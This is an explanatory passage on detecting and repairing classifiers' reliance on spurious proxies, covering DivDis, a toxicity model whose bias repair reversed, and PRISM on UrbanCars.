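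A dataset may already contain conflicting examples that nobody has labelled as conflicting. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) looked for them in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two proxies, the background and an object next to the car. They used CLIP's representations to measure the similarity between pictures from different categories. Of all 16 million such pairs, 18.1% shared a background or object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

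When two pictures share a proxy but have different labels, the proxy must point to the wrong label for at least one of them. A developer can look for such cases by inspecting pairs of examples that the network represents similarly but that have different labels. Any feature the two examples share is worth testing as a possible proxy.

If every labelled example is consistent with the proxy, unlabelled data may still help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method called DivDis. In the paper's example, every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, so the labels fit both an animal classifier and a background classifier. DivDis trains both and then chooses between them.

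The network has two output layers, called heads, on top of shared features, and both are trained to fit the labelled pictures. On the unlabelled pictures, training also makes their predictions as close to statistically independent as possible, so that one head's prediction reveals little about the other's. If training simply rewarded disagreement, one head could output the opposite of the other while using the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

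Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, which trains classifiers to disagree, on a version of Waterbirds whose labelled data included no birds on the "wrong" background. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% using 16 extra labels. Combining two ordinarily trained networks gave 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better of two separately trained networks gave only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the classifiers to disagree.

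A developer checking a finished classifier may find the disputed pictures more useful than the new heads. These pictures show where the labelled data don't determine the answer, and once they have labels, she can test her classifier on them.

DivDis fails if the unlabelled data have the same link between proxy and concept. If they include no cows in the desert, for example, there are no images on which the heads would make different predictions. Two heads may also miss the concept if the data contain several proxies. On the celebrity photographs with their usual mixture of groups, DivDis had 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a rival method whose settings the researchers had chosen using group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the rival's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%. Each DivDis training step takes about twice as much computation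 as usual.

### A repair that reversed the bias

A classifier needs new tests after a repair, because training it to stop using a proxy in one way can make it use the same proxy in another. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found this in a model for detecting toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it because an earlier version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity.

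Wong and colleagues replaced the last layer of each version with a sparse one, which is easier to interpret because it uses only a few of the network's features. For each feature, they collected the words that activated it most. In the original model, identity words made up 27% of the words for features that indicated toxicity. In the repaired model, they made up none of those words, but 43% of the words for features that indicated a comment was *not* toxic.

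The researchers tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the repaired model with the sparse layer had correctly labelled toxic. The addition changed the label to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. With its standard last layer, the model labelled the same altered comments non-toxic 62.2% of the time. Testing only for harmless comments wrongly labelled toxic could have missed this new problem.

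The percentages don't show how strongly the word affected the model. In the paper's three printed examples, the toxicity score fell only from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, just enough to cross the 0.5 threshold. Adding an unrelated word to the end of the same comments would show how much of the drop comes from adding any out-of-place word.

Repairing one proxy can also expose reliance on another. In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier adds up the evidence from the concept and each proxy, and is right when the total is positive. Suppose a boat's shape adds 2, and two proxies, water and a jetty, add 1 and 2.5 when present and subtract the same amounts when absent. A boat on open water with no jetty scores 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is correct. If the developer removes the reliance on water, the same boat scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier gets it wrong. A boat with neither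 water nor jetty improves from −1.5 to −0.5 but is still misclassified. In this model, such a repair never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower another group's accuracy. Alavi found signs of the same effect in deep networks.

Mertia and colleagues tested PRISM on UrbanCars. In this method, a language model guesses the likely proxies from the category names, and software removes the corresponding directions from CLIP's representation. Worst-group accuracy also fell here, from 38.71% without any repair to 3.23% with PRISM. The language model could guess that certain cars appear against certain backgrounds, but it had no information about which objects the dataset's creators had pasted beside them.

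When the researchers supplied the true names of both proxies, worst-group accuracy was still only 17.74%. They suggest that the directions for the two proxies overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. The repair probably also removed information about the cars, because overall accuracy with these names fell from 81.18% to 67.94%.
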